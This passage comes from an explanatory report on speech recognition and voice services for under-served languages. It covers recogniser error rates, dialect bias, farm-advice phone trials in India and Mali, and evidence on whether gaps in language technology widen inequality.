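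| Speech recogniser | Median share of fields correct | Median drop compared with perfect transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 91.8% | 7.4 points |
| Saaras v3 | 90.7% | 7.7 points |
| Nova-3 | 85.5% | 13.6 points |

The drop of up to about 41 points given in the paper's summary comes from a single pair, the language model GLM-5.1 with Scribe v2. GLM-5.1 lost about 9 points with Saaras v3 and 13 with Nova-3. The other 32 pairs lost between 1 and 16 points, most of them about 7 to 15.

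The rules corrected some of the language models' mistakes. Given perfect transcripts, Gemini 3 Flash handled 96% of individual answers correctly, and all its mistakes were numbers in the wrong format. The rules converted these numbers, so every field in its finished forms was right.

Errors at one step can also offset errors at another. Four of the 11 language models handled individual answers better with Scribe v2's imperfect transcripts than with perfect ones. With the imperfect transcripts, GPT-5.4-mini's score on individual answers rose from 92.3% to 96.8%, but the share of correct fields in its finished forms fell from 98.4% to 90.1%. Testing each part separately would therefore have poorly predicted how well the whole service worked.

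For the pilot, the team chose Scribe v2 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which got 92.5% of fields right. A misspelled name may not matter much, but one wrong digit in a phone number could mean the health programme never reaches the mother.

Real calls may go worse than the simulated ones. The scripted answers were clear and complete, while real callers hesitate, correct themselves and give partial answers. The simulated calls also had only one sound problem at a time. Dalmia and colleagues recommend safeguards to confirm or correct the recorded information before anyone uses the system on a large scale.

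### Farmers' questions in Hindi, Telugu and Odia

Chandrashekar and colleagues, who work for Digital Green, tested up to ten speech recognisers on 10,934 real recordings from farmers and the advisers who visit them. The recordings came from FarmerChat, the advice service that Digital Green developed further during the AIEP project. The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to compare the best recogniser's transcripts with human ones and assess whether they were good enough to answer the farmer's question.

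| | Hindi | Telugu | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest word error rate | 16.2% | 33.2% | 35.1% |
| Excellent transcript | 32.1% | 45.2% | 24.1% |
| Acceptable, same advice | 31.3% | 27.8% | 25.7% |
| Poor, different advice | 18.2% | 15.1% | 28.3% |
| Unusable, different meaning | 18.4% | 11.9% | 21.9% |

Telugu had twice the word error rate of Hindi, but GPT-4o rated its transcripts as more useful. It scored about 73% of them as excellent or acceptable, compared with 63% in Hindi and 50% in Odia. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that Telugu questions are shorter and that the errors may fall on less important words. They also warn that GPT-4o may not judge the languages consistently, and nobody checked its scores against human judgements.

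Their other measurements suggest that word error rate exaggerates the difference between Hindi and Telugu. Telugu builds long words by adding endings, which tends to raise its word error rate. The character error rates were much closer, at 12.5% for Hindi and 16.2% for Telugu.

The team also calculated a weighted word error rate, in which mistakes on farming words count for more. Core terms such as crops and pests have a weight of 4, and ordinary words have a weight of 1. Suppose a five-word question contains one crop name and four ordinary words, for a total weight of 8. Getting any one word wrong gives an unweighted error rate of 20%. The weighted rate is 50% if the wrong word is the crop name and 12.5% if it is one of the others.

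On this measure, the score for Google's speech recogniser rose from 16.2% to 24.5% in Hindi and fell from 33.2% to 28.7% in Telugu. The difference between the languages shrank from 17 points to about four. Digital Green chose the weights itself, and different weights could change the result, but the direction of the change is consistent with GPT-4o's ratings.

FormBharo's tests show the same weakness in word error rate. Nova-3 had the lowest ordinary rate of five recognisers, at 83%. After a language model filtered out similar-sounding spellings and differences that did not affect the meaning, all five rates fell to between 5% and 13%, and Nova-3's was the second-highest.

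Singh and colleagues list the farming words that recognisers most often got wrong in Digital Green's recordings. These Hindi examples sound alike but would lead to very different advice:

| What the farmer said | What the software wrote | Times |
|---|---|---|
| *davā*, medicine or pesticide | *dāvā*, claim | 335 |
| *khād*, fertiliser | *khādya*, food | 194 |
| *bīj*, seed | *bīch*, in between | 153 |
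| *ropne*, to transplant | *rokne*, to stop | 88 |

A language model classified the point of the question as lost in 6% of recordings with little background noise and 10% of those with a lot. Both shares are well below the 12–22% of transcripts that were unusable in the earlier test. The two studies used different recordings and definitions of failure, so the true share of lost questions remains uncertain.

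Other people's voices are a larger problem. About one recording in five contains more than one speaker, often because a relative or adviser is helping the farmer use the app. Digital Green built a system that removes noise where that helps, keeps only the farmer's voice, and corrects garbled farming words using a list of about 18,000 terms. It works with existing speech recognisers without retraining them.

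The system lowered word error rates by 16–23% for three cloud recognisers and by 5% for a recogniser that runs on a phone or similar device. These are relative reductions, so a cloud recogniser's 30% error rate would fall to 23–25%. For recordings with several speakers, the cloud recognisers' error rates fell by 32–42%.

Singh and colleagues did not measure whether farmers got better advice as a result. They designed a final check to stop bad transcripts from reaching the language model but had not yet tested it. The service that farmers were using still sent garbled questions to the model along with clear ones.

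### Misheard in a supported language

People can also have trouble with voice technology when it supports their language but not the way they speak it. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of Black speakers' recordings, compared with 1.6% of white speakers'.

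Pronunciation is a more likely cause of the gap than vocabulary, because the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Error rates for Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used few features of African American English, were close to those for white speakers in California.

Those five systems are now old, but newer ones have not clearly closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. For each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

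The test covered only 16 systems, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in the other six. Still, some newer systems were clearly worse for some speakers. For English speakers whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda, MMS had an error rate on one set of short sentences 65 points higher than the Whisper version released before it. MMS covers many more languages than Whisper, so adding languages does not necessarily help people who speak a supported language with an unfamiliar accent.

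*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined two features of that dialect in 10,036 recorded utterances: shortening final consonants, as when "test" becomes "tes'", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more, while a shortened consonant mostly affected the word itself. When both occurred, their effects added up rather than multiplied, although the study could have missed a moderate interaction. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors from either feature.

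Many speakers respond by changing how they talk. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 people from four American communities whose English differs from the standard variety. When software failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites that offered the option, 71% slowed down. One participant from the Gulf Coast described using "my white voice" for Siri, and one from Atlanta reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language".

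The survey had no comparison group of standard American English speakers, many of whom presumably repeat themselves too, so it cannot show how much of this effort is due to dialect. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 108 people that provides stronger evidence of an emotional effect. Black participants reported lower self-esteem after a voice assistant made many errors, while white participants did not.

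Someone who speaks only Gikuyu has fewer options than these English speakers, because slowing down or changing accent will not help if the service has no Gikuyu recogniser. The caller could ask someone else to speak, as 22% of Liang and Wassink's participants sometimes did, but that means sharing a health or money problem with another person.

Repeated failures may also make the software harder to improve. Cunningham and colleagues argue that when people give up on a service, its developers receive fewer corrections and recordings, so accuracy stays low and more people give up. They do not measure this cycle. In Liang and Wassink's survey, half of the participants said they stop using the technology when it fails, which fits the first part of the argument. But all of them still used voice technology regularly, so many had probably stopped only for a while or for certain tasks. Three-quarters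 were willing to provide recordings of their speech to help improve it.

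## Who depends on voice services, and what do they gain from one in their own language?

Voice services matter most to people who can't read, blind people, speakers of unwritten languages, and people whose phones can only make calls and send texts. Trials in India and Mali found that farmers who received spoken advice in a local language changed how they farmed. Both services used recorded speech, and in the Indian one human experts answered questions. Neither trial compared the same advice in different languages. The trials are therefore better evidence for spoken advice in general than for speech recognition or for any particular language.

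### People who cannot rely on text

UNESCO estimates that 739 million people aged 15 and over lacked basic literacy skills in 2024, nearly two-thirds of them women. Some of these 739 million people could use a voice service in a language that already has one. There seems to be no global count of them, because literacy statistics don't usually record which second languages people understand.

In parts of Mozambique, only 20% of women understand Portuguese. In ICTworks' *Voice Isn't Failing LMICs* (2026), Aimee Ansari, who runs CLEAR Global, cites a government figure that 81% of women there are not literate. If both figures describe the same women, at least 61% cannot read and would not understand a phone line in Portuguese.

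Ansari also states that two-thirds of the world's languages have no written form, which is at the high end of estimates. The share of people affected is much lower because unwritten languages tend to have few speakers, many of whom can read another language. For those who can't, recorded messages still work because they don't require a written form of the language.

Owners of basic phones are even harder to count. The GSMA, a mobile industry body, estimated that about 3.1 billion people in 2024 lived within range of mobile internet but didn't use it, a total that includes children and people with no phone. On a basic phone, the alternatives to a voice line are text messages and simple text menus. The designers of Avaaj Otalo, a Gujarati phone service for farmers, considered text messages but found that most of the farmers they interviewed didn't read or write them. In the AIEP project, Collis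 and colleagues found phone lines indispensable for reaching women and older farmers, although younger users were comfortable with WhatsApp.

These groups overlap, so adding up the figures would count many people twice. A woman in rural Mozambique may speak a language with little written material, own only a basic phone and be unable to read.

### Blind readers and missing synthetic voices

About 43 million people worldwide were blind in 2020. Blind people usually operate a phone or computer with a screen reader, software that speaks what is on the screen. A screen reader needs a synthetic voice in the language of the text, because nobody can record every message and web page in advance.

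Leading AI services offer synthetic voices in around 140 languages, according to *The Missing Voices*, an article by the DAISY Consortium, an international group of organisations that work on accessible reading. Guaraní, an official language of Paraguay, has a synthetic voice, but it sounds too robotic for reading at length. Blind people whose first language is Guaraní often use Spanish voices instead. They can get braille in Guaraní, but the audio material is often just short excerpts.

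Northern Sámi, the most widely spoken of the Sámi languages of northern Europe, has no synthetic voice that publishers can widely use for accessible books, so a narrator has to record each one. Studios have only two narrators available. Readers can choose from about 60 audiobooks, and producers add about two a year. At that rate, doubling the collection would take 30 years. Occhini and colleagues found more AI models for several Sámi languages than the languages' size would predict, but evidently none has solved this problem.

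How good a voice has to be depends on what it reads. A robotic voice may be good enough to tell a farmer when to plant beans, but a student who has to listen for hours every day may need a better one. Where an open model includes a voice for a language, someone still has to make it work with screen readers and check that people can bear to listen to it read a whole textbook. The World Blind Union and an international council for the education of people with visual impairment have jointly called the lack of high-quality synthetic speech a human rights issue.

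### Speaking or pressing keys

Experiments from around 2009 gave conflicting results on whether speaking works better than pressing keys for people who can't read when they use a phone service.

In *A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces*, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) tested a key-press version and a speech version of Avaaj Otalo with 45 farmers, most of whom had less than an eighth-grade education. Each farmer used one version to listen to announcements, find a radio programme and record a question. Farmers who pressed keys completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 61% for those who spoke. In the key-press group, 81% reported no difficulty giving the system instructions, compared with 38% in the speech group.

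The team gives two likely reasons. The software recognised only single words, so a farmer had to say "question" instead of "I want to ask a question", and many found this unnatural. Farmers also had trouble recovering from mistakes. Those using speech completed 67% of tasks when the software recognised every word, but only 42% when it got at least one wrong. The dozen or so farmers with more schooling did slightly better with speech than with keys, but with so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

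A longer test outside the laboratory, reported in *Avaaj Otalo* (Patel, Chittamuru and colleagues, 2010), had a similar result. Farmers used the voice service for seven months and could choose on each call whether to speak or press keys. All 36 users who gave interviews preferred keys and found speech more prone to errors. The conditions put speech at a disadvantage, because IBM had trained the recogniser on American English and many callers were in noisy places. All the users were men, because the team had difficulty finding women farmers with their own mobile phones.

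Sherwani, Palijo and colleagues (2009), in *Speech vs. touch-tone*, found the opposite with community health workers in Pakistan. Speech did significantly better than key presses, whether or not the workers read well. In their slides, Patel and colleagues compared their own experiment with this study and two others, one of American office workers and one by Grover, Plauche and colleagues (2009), *HIV health information access using spoken dialogue systems*.

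| Participants | Speech recognition | Training first? | Did better with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM staff, United States | Whole sentences, about 80% accurate | No | Keys | Speech |
| Low-literacy hospital staff, Botswana | A person posing as the software, 100% accurate | Yes | No significant difference | Keys |
| Community health workers, Pakistan | Adapted from another language, 93% accurate | Yes | Speech | Neither |
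| Farmers, Gujarat | Adapted from English, 94% accurate | No | Keys | Neither |

Recognition accuracy was almost the same in Pakistan and Gujarat, so it can't explain why the two differ. Training is a more likely explanation. *Voice Interfaces for Underserved Communities* (2021) also reports that health workers in Pakistan used a speech service well once someone had shown them how. But training probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because participants in Botswana had both training and perfect recognition and still did no better with speech. The health workers may also have been more comfortable with the subject than the farmers were with a talking computer.

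All the studies of people with limited literacy tested speech mainly as a way to choose from a menu. Speech has little advantage over keys for that, and keys work in every language. In Gujarat, farmers pressed keys to reach the right section of the service and then spoke their questions, which staff and other farmers answered. One farmer asked how to protect millet from hot wind, which a keypad menu could not have captured.

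Newer services accept whole sentences, so users no longer need awkward single-word commands. Speech recognition still makes mistakes, so it may be best to have users press keys for simple choices and speak only to ask questions.

### A voice prototype against a government form

A more recent study, *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access* (Chaitra, Voora and colleagues, 2025), compared a form-based app with a conversational one. India's myScheme app helps people find welfare schemes, but users first have to enter their personal details. The researchers built an alternative called Prabodhini, in which users describe their situation by speaking or typing and a language model suggests schemes. One man gave the name of his village and asked which schemes could help him open a stationery shop.

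The team tested two apps, Prabodhini and myScheme, with 15 low-paid workers, mostly cleaners and security guards, at a university campus in South India. Twelve spoke Telugu as their first language and three spoke Hindi. Prabodhini supported both languages, while myScheme offered only English and Hindi.

All 15 participants found a scheme with Prabodhini, taking 49 seconds on average. Only nine found one with myScheme, taking 118 seconds on average, and most of them needed help. All nine were faster with Prabodhini, averaging 44 seconds. The times leave out delays in fetching data. Five of the Prabodhini times were five seconds or less, so they probably also leave out most of the wait for the language model's reply.

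Chaitra and colleagues say the other six could not use myScheme because it lacked Telugu, although their tables list one of the six as a Hindi speaker. The form was also hard to understand in any language. For example, it asked whether people worked in the "organised" sector. Participants also thought "city" and "village" would be clearer than "urban" and "rural".

Prabodhini therefore differed from myScheme in language, wording and letting people speak, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. A plainly worded Telugu version of the form might have helped a lot without any speech recognition. Five participants also had trouble with the microphone, partly because the app didn't make clear when it was listening.

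### Recorded lessons in Mali

In October and November 2022, farmers in 40 villages in southern Mali received seven automated phone calls in Bambara. Each call had a recorded lesson on a subject such as compost or pests, and a short quiz that farmers answered on the keypad. Farmers in another 40 villages received no calls. Grovermann, Wossen and colleagues assigned the villages at random (*From advice to action*, 2026), so any large later difference between the groups was probably due to the lessons.

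In June 2024, interviewers asked all 451 households in the study which of six farming practices they had used in the last planting season. Households in villages without lessons used 2.3 on average, and those in villages with lessons used 0.53 more, an increase of 23%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the paper's standard error, is about 0.24 to 0.82 practices.

Two practices account for about 60% of the increase. The share of households covering soil with plant residues rose by 19 percentage points, and the share using the recommended pest control rose by 13. Use of each of the other four practices rose by five or six points, which could be due to chance. Many farmers already made compost, so the lesson on it had less to add.

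The results are based on what farmers told interviewers, and nobody checked the fields. Grovermann and colleagues don't expect this to bias the comparison, because they assigned the villages at random. But even with random assignment, farmers who heard the lessons could still give the answers they think an interviewer wants. Household heads in the lesson villages were also more likely to have formal education at the start (39%, compared with 25% in the other villages). The paper gives group sizes of 244 and 239, which add up to 483 instead of 451.

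Even if the increase is real, the paper doesn't show how much of it came from the language. No group received the same lessons in French, by text message or from a visiting adviser. The villages are in a part of Mali where many people speak Senufo languages, so Bambara may have been a second language for some of the farmers. The paper doesn't report results by first language. A trial that randomly assigned Senufo speakers to lessons in Senufo or Bambara would measure the effect of language directly.

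The service did not use speech recognition either. Its success is evidence that recordings can work on their own, although results elsewhere are mixed. Grovermann and colleagues cite one trial in which voice messages alone had no significant effect, and another in which phone messages changed how farmers controlled pests only when the farmers also saw field demonstrations.

### A farmers' phone line in Gujarat

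After the early tests of Avaaj Otalo, economists ran a randomised trial of the service with 1,200 farmers in 40 villages, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton Farmers in Gujarat*. *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2020) reports that over two years, farmers trusted the service, used it instead of other sources of information, and consistently adopted the inputs it recommended for cotton.

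It is less clear whether the farmers became better off. *'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2016), a working-paper version of the published article, reported that yields rose by 28% for cumin, and by 8.6% for cotton among farmers who received reminders. The published article found no systematic gains in yields or profits, so the earlier figures are weak evidence that the advice raised incomes.

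On average, farmers would pay less for the service than it cost to run during the trial, but it may still be a worthwhile investment. The working paper found that farmers outside the service also changed their practices and lost less to pests when more of their peers were using it. Farmers have no reason to count these benefits to others when deciding what to pay, which is an argument for a subsidy.

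The cost of a call can keep people from using a voice service. Patel (2011), in *Sharing Information in Rural Communities Through Voice Interaction*, compared the first seven months of 2009, when calls to Avaaj Otalo were free, with the same months of 2011, when callers paid. The weekly average fell from 238 calls to 100, and calls became less than half as long. Other things also changed in those two years, but farmers who pay by the minute have an obvious reason to keep calls short.

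### Who uses the new AI services?

The research company 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 farmers who had used the AIEP services in Kenya and Bihar. The services had an average net promoter score of 60, while other digital services for farmers had scored 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. The net promoter score is the percentage of users who rate their willingness to recommend a service at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below. Women, who made up 38% of the sample, gave higher scores than men.

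But the people surveyed were not typical small farmers, since 30% had a degree from a university, polytechnic or other higher education institution. A third of all users said the advice was not easy to understand, and Collis and colleagues report that this was more common among the less educated. The share among users without a degree must therefore be between 33% and 47%, and would be 47% if no graduate had difficulty. Typical farmers would probably struggle more than the people surveyed did.

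The survey covered only people who had used the services, so it left out farmers who spoke only Gikuyu or Bhojpuri. Farmers also faced obstacles other than language. Half of those who had not acted on the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies such as seed and fertiliser.

Randomised trials of FarmerChat, one of the AIEP services, should give a better idea of what farmers gain. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a trial with 3,000 farmers in 600 villages of Nakuru County, Kenya. Researchers randomly divided the villages into four equal groups, which receive the app, a motivational video, both or neither. The trial is due to end in March 2027.

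The Ethiopian trial covers about 2,600 households in 317 villages of the Oromia region and runs until January 2028, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026). In one group of villages, only the government's farm advisers learn to use FarmerChat. In a second group, the advisers also introduce it to farmers. A third group gets neither intervention. The results should show whether farmers gain more from using the app themselves than from talking to an adviser who has it.

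Neither registry entry gives results yet. A finding of no significant effect on income in Ethiopia would be hard to interpret, because the trial can reliably detect only a rise of about 21% or more in farm revenue. An earlier review of digital farm advice, which Grovermann and colleagues cite, found that yields rose by just 4% on average. If FarmerChat brought a worthwhile benefit of that size, the trial would probably miss it.

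Neither trial varies the language of the advice, but a smaller study in Malawi covers language preferences. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Digital Advisory Channels for Women Farmers in Malawi* (2026), researchers planned to give 1,050 women either a short lesson on soil, delivered by text and voice message or through an app, or an unrelated video. In some villages, the women would also choose between hypothetical services that differ in features such as language, format and cost. Their choices should show how much they value each feature, though people may choose differently when spending their own money. The fieldwork was due to finish in March 2026, but the registry entry has no results.

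### Recordings, radio and human operators

Much of what farmers need to know is the same for everyone in a district, and recordings or radio can deliver it without any speech model. The weekly radio programme that inspired Avaaj Otalo had an estimated 500,000 listeners within its first year. In the Mali trial, 84% of households owned a radio. The Indian state of Odisha runs a phone service that sends farmers recorded advice, and the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* puts its reach at 7 million farmers. Digital Green's AI chatbot had reached 460,000 farmers and advisers in five countries. "Reached" may mean no more than one call or one question, but the figure for the recorded service is about 15 times the chatbot's.

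Farmers can't get answers about their own fields from a recording or a broadcast, and there are seldom enough people to answer such questions. In the busiest weeks of the growing season, the nonprofit behind the Gujarat radio programme received over 100 phone calls and 40 letters a week. On Avaaj Otalo, farmers posted 610 questions in seven months and received 286 answers, 164 from staff and 122 from other farmers. More than half the questions went unanswered on the forum, even though the service had only about 50 users at a time.

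AI could answer more questions at a lower cost per question. The World Bank article reports that combining AI with human advisers can cut the cost of advice from about $5 per farmer a year to under $1. That saving depends on software recognising farmers' speech correctly, which it often fails to do. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, by Babu and Ramadugo, reports that the Indian company Farm Vaidya found error rates of 50% or more when it tried open speech recognition models in the field. Ramadugo is Farm Vaidya's chief executive and the company is building its own recogniser, so it has an interest in that finding, but the figure is in line with the independent tests of open models on everyday speech.

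Operators who speak the caller's language can answer calls without speech recognition, and for a small service they may also be cheaper. At the hourly price of the Hausa recordings, 200 hours of speech would cost $69,000. If an operator earns $4 an hour and handles six calls an hour, the same money would pay for 17,250 hours of work, or about 103,500 calls. Avaaj Otalo served about 35,000 calls between 2009 and 2011, so a service of that size would spend less on operators than on the recordings alone.

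The comparison shifts in favor of the recordings if several services share them, because every extra call takes up an operator's time. An operator paid $4 an hour may also lack the expertise to give farm advice. The operator could put the caller's question to an AI system in a language it handles well, then explain the answer in the caller's language. The farm advisers in the Ethiopian trial could do much the same, and callers would need only a basic phone.

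## Do gaps in language technology widen social inequality?

Gaps in language technology may widen social inequality, but nobody has shown this directly. Poorer groups usually have worse language technology, and people use AI less in countries whose main language has little digital text. But differences in income, electricity, internet access and age account for most of that gap in use. In the main study, the remaining gap is about two percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Nearly all the evidence is about how many people use chatbots, which they mostly type to, rather than voice services, and it doesn't measure what users gain.

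### Three separate claims

People who say that language technology widens inequality may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Poorer groups are worse served | A comparison of how well technology works in each language with how much money its speakers have |
| Being worse served makes them lose out | People who are alike in other ways do worse when a service lacks their language |
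| The difference in outcomes grows over time | Income, health or schooling of the same groups, measured over several years |

There is good evidence that language technology usually serves poorer groups worse. Blasi and colleagues found, for example, that research on a language is more closely tied to its speakers' wealth than to their number. One exception is Wu Chinese, which has few AI models for its number of speakers even though they live in and around Shanghai, one of the richest parts of China.

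Most Wu speakers also know Mandarin and can use services in that language instead. A farmer in northern Mozambique who speaks no Portuguese has no alternative. But even she may lose nothing if she has no phone, or if the advice would not have helped her. To show that she is worse off without the service, researchers would have to compare her with a similar farmer who has it.

Suppose the comparison shows that advice would have added $50 to the yearly income of a farmer who earns $1,000 without it. If a farmer who gets the advice spends the extra money, the income gap between them stays at $50 a year. If she invests it and her income rises by a further 5% every year, the gap reaches about $630 a year after ten years. The two cases would look the same in a single year of data.

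### Why the gap might widen

In 1970, Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien of the University of Minnesota proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis. They argued that when the mass media bring more information into a society, people with more education and money absorb it faster, so differences in knowledge grow. Better-educated people read more easily, often already know something about the subject, and have friends who discuss it.

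The three researchers were thinking mainly of print. They thought television might reduce differences in some areas, because watching it depends less on schooling than reading does. The same is true of listening to a phone line, so by the same reasoning, voice services may spread knowledge more evenly than text does.

Later researchers applied similar ideas to computers and the internet. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) summarises this work as three levels of digital divide. The first is in access to the technology, the second is in skills and use, and the third is in who benefits or is harmed. Early studies of the internet found that better-educated people used it more for email, news and finding information, while less-educated people spent more time on social media. In Egypt, a lack of material in people's main language limited what they could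 do online.

A Gikuyu-speaking farmer could face all three divides when using one advice line. She needs a phone, then a service in Gikuyu and the confidence to ask it a useful question, and then the money to act on the answer. Adding Gikuyu would not help her afford fertiliser, and some users of the AIEP farming services could not act on advice because they lacked money or supplies.

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, argues more generally that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions people already have, so those who start with more gain more from it. Suppose one group earns 10 and another earns 2, and a new service raises each group's earnings by half. They then earn 15 and 3, so the difference between them grows from 8 to 12, although the richer group still earns five times as much.

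If the service does not support the poorer group's language, that group stays at 2 and the difference grows to 13. In this example, supporting the language reduces the growth in the difference only from five points to four. Toyama's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that better language support would make people more equal, and it gives little reason to think that missing languages are a main cause of inequality.

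### Why the gap might narrow

A voice service could help people with little schooling most, because they have the fewest other ways to get the same information. A farmer who can read can already use a leaflet or search the web, so a call offering the same advice would help her less than it would help a neighbour who cannot read. This holds only if the service works about as well for both of them, but people with less education found the AIEP services harder to understand.

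Languages that get this technology late may also catch up quickly. Developers can adapt a recogniser trained on other languages, as they did for Kinyarwanda with 50 hours of speech, and an accurate translation system could open existing material to new readers all at once. Development researchers use the term leapfrogging when latecomers skip a stage that others went through. Many African countries, for example, adopted mobile phones without first building landlines to most homes.

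A growing gap can also be temporary. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people remain to adopt them. In this invented example, two groups follow the same curve, but one is four years behind.

| Year | Earlier group using it | Later group using it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.5% | 8.5 points | 6.8 |
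| 4 | 45% | 10% | 35 points | 4.5 |
| 8 | 86% | 45% | 41 points | 1.9 |
| 12 | 98% | 86% | 12 points | 1.1 |

The difference between the earlier and later groups quadruples over the first four years, but the later group ends up nearly level. The delay could still do lasting damage if the earlier group invested its gains in the meantime.

Another objection to the claim that language gaps widen inequality is that language matters less than other obstacles. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as obstacles to adoption, but not language. However, it also recommends adapting small, cheap AI systems to local languages, so it evidently treats language as important too.

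### Experiments on who gains from AI advice

Experiments within a single country or company are the best way to find out whether AI helps people who are already ahead more than those who are behind. Two well-known studies had opposite results.

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp and compared them with owners who received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on business performance. It improved performance by around 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well, but reduced it by around 8% for those whose businesses had been doing badly. Judging from their messages, this may be because the struggling owners asked about harder problems, for which the AI's advice was less useful.

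Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers, many of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. The assistant also made the English of workers outside the United States more fluent, so in this case AI reduced a disadvantage that came from language.

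The difference probably comes from how much judgement each task required. The support workers received suggestions based on what skilled colleagues did in similar conversations. The Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. A farmer ringing an advice line is in much the same position as the owners, so the benefits may remain uneven even if the line supports every language.

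Neither study varied the language of the AI, so neither can show how much people lose when their language is unsupported. Supporting one more language could also narrow the gap between language groups while widening the gap within one. If a Gikuyu line helped only farmers who could afford fertiliser, Gikuyu speakers as a group would catch up with Swahili speakers, but richer Gikuyu speakers would pull further ahead of poorer ones.

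### The main comparison between countries

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft's AI for Good laboratory tried to separate the effect of language from that of poverty. They sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups using a large collection of web text. They then used a language model to identify each country's dominant language from the CIA's *World Factbook*, and assigned the country to that language's group.

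Across 147 economies, 9.9% of working-age people in low-resource countries used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere, up from 8.5% and 17.2% the year before. Low-resource countries also tend to be poorer and have fewer people online, so the study used four methods to adjust for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population.

| Method | Difference in AI use (points) | 95% confidence interval |
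|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −1.88 | −3.77 to 0.01 |
| Weighting | −2.32 | −3.89 to −0.75 |
| Weighting plus a model of the outcome | −1.69 | −3.48 to 0.09 |
| Weighted model for percentages (main result) | −2.07 | −3.76 to −0.38 |

Adjusting for income, infrastructure and age reduces the difference from 11.4 points to 2.1. If the adjustment is right, these factors account for roughly four-fifths of the raw difference.

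The paper describes AI use in low-resource countries as about 20% lower because of language. That figure is the 2.1-point shortfall divided by these countries' actual usage level of 10%. A shortfall is usually divided by the expected level, which here is the 12.1% the model predicts without the language disadvantage. That gives 17%.

Two of the four intervals include zero, though only just. All four estimates are negative and close together, but they come from the same countries, so their agreement is weaker support than it may seem. A real association is likely, but its size is uncertain, with the main result's interval running from 4% to 38% of current use.

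The wide intervals are partly due to a shortage of suitable comparisons. The weighting methods give the most weight to comparison countries that resemble the low-resource ones, so a rich country with universal internet access counts for very little. A standard formula shows how much information remains:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the weight of each comparison country. If ten countries have a weight of 1 and ninety have a weight of 0.05, the effective sample size is 14.5² / 10.225, or about 21. The study's effective sample size was 21.1, so its weighted results in effect compare low-resource countries with about 21 others, and a few unusual comparison countries could change the answer.

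The choice of adjustments could bias the result in either direction. The team did not adjust for literacy or schooling, which tend to be lower in many of the low-resource countries, so some of the 2.1 points may reflect schooling instead of language. But some people may stay offline because they find little in their own language. If so, adjusting for internet access hides part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

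### Countries in the wrong group

A country's official or dominant language can be a poor guide to what its people speak. Misra, Zamir and colleagues class Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Nigeria, Mali and Haiti as high-resource countries, presumably because of Portuguese, English and French, but many people there do not speak those languages well. They also class Paraguay as high-resource, although they give Guaraní, which most Paraguayans speak, as an example of a low-resource language. Conversely, they class Indonesia as low-resource, although they list Indonesian as a mid-resource language.

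Errors like these would usually make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the true difference could be larger than 2.1 points. The paper reports that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects, but acknowledges that reliable data on second languages is often missing.

Comparisons between individual countries show how much a label matters. The figures for AI use and income below come from *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure of AI use.

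| Country | Language label | Income per person | Working-age people using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | Low-resource | $8,053 | 6.2% |
| Georgia | Mid-resource | $8,284 | 17.3% |
| Philippines | Low-resource | $3,805 | 17.1% |
| Morocco | Mid-resource | $3,771 | 10.6% |

Armenia and Georgia are neighbours with similar incomes, and the difference between them fits the language explanation well. The Philippines and Morocco also have similar incomes, but the Philippines is ahead despite being classed as low-resource. That label describes Filipinos' situation badly, because English is an official language there and many of them use it online.

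### What counts as an AI user?

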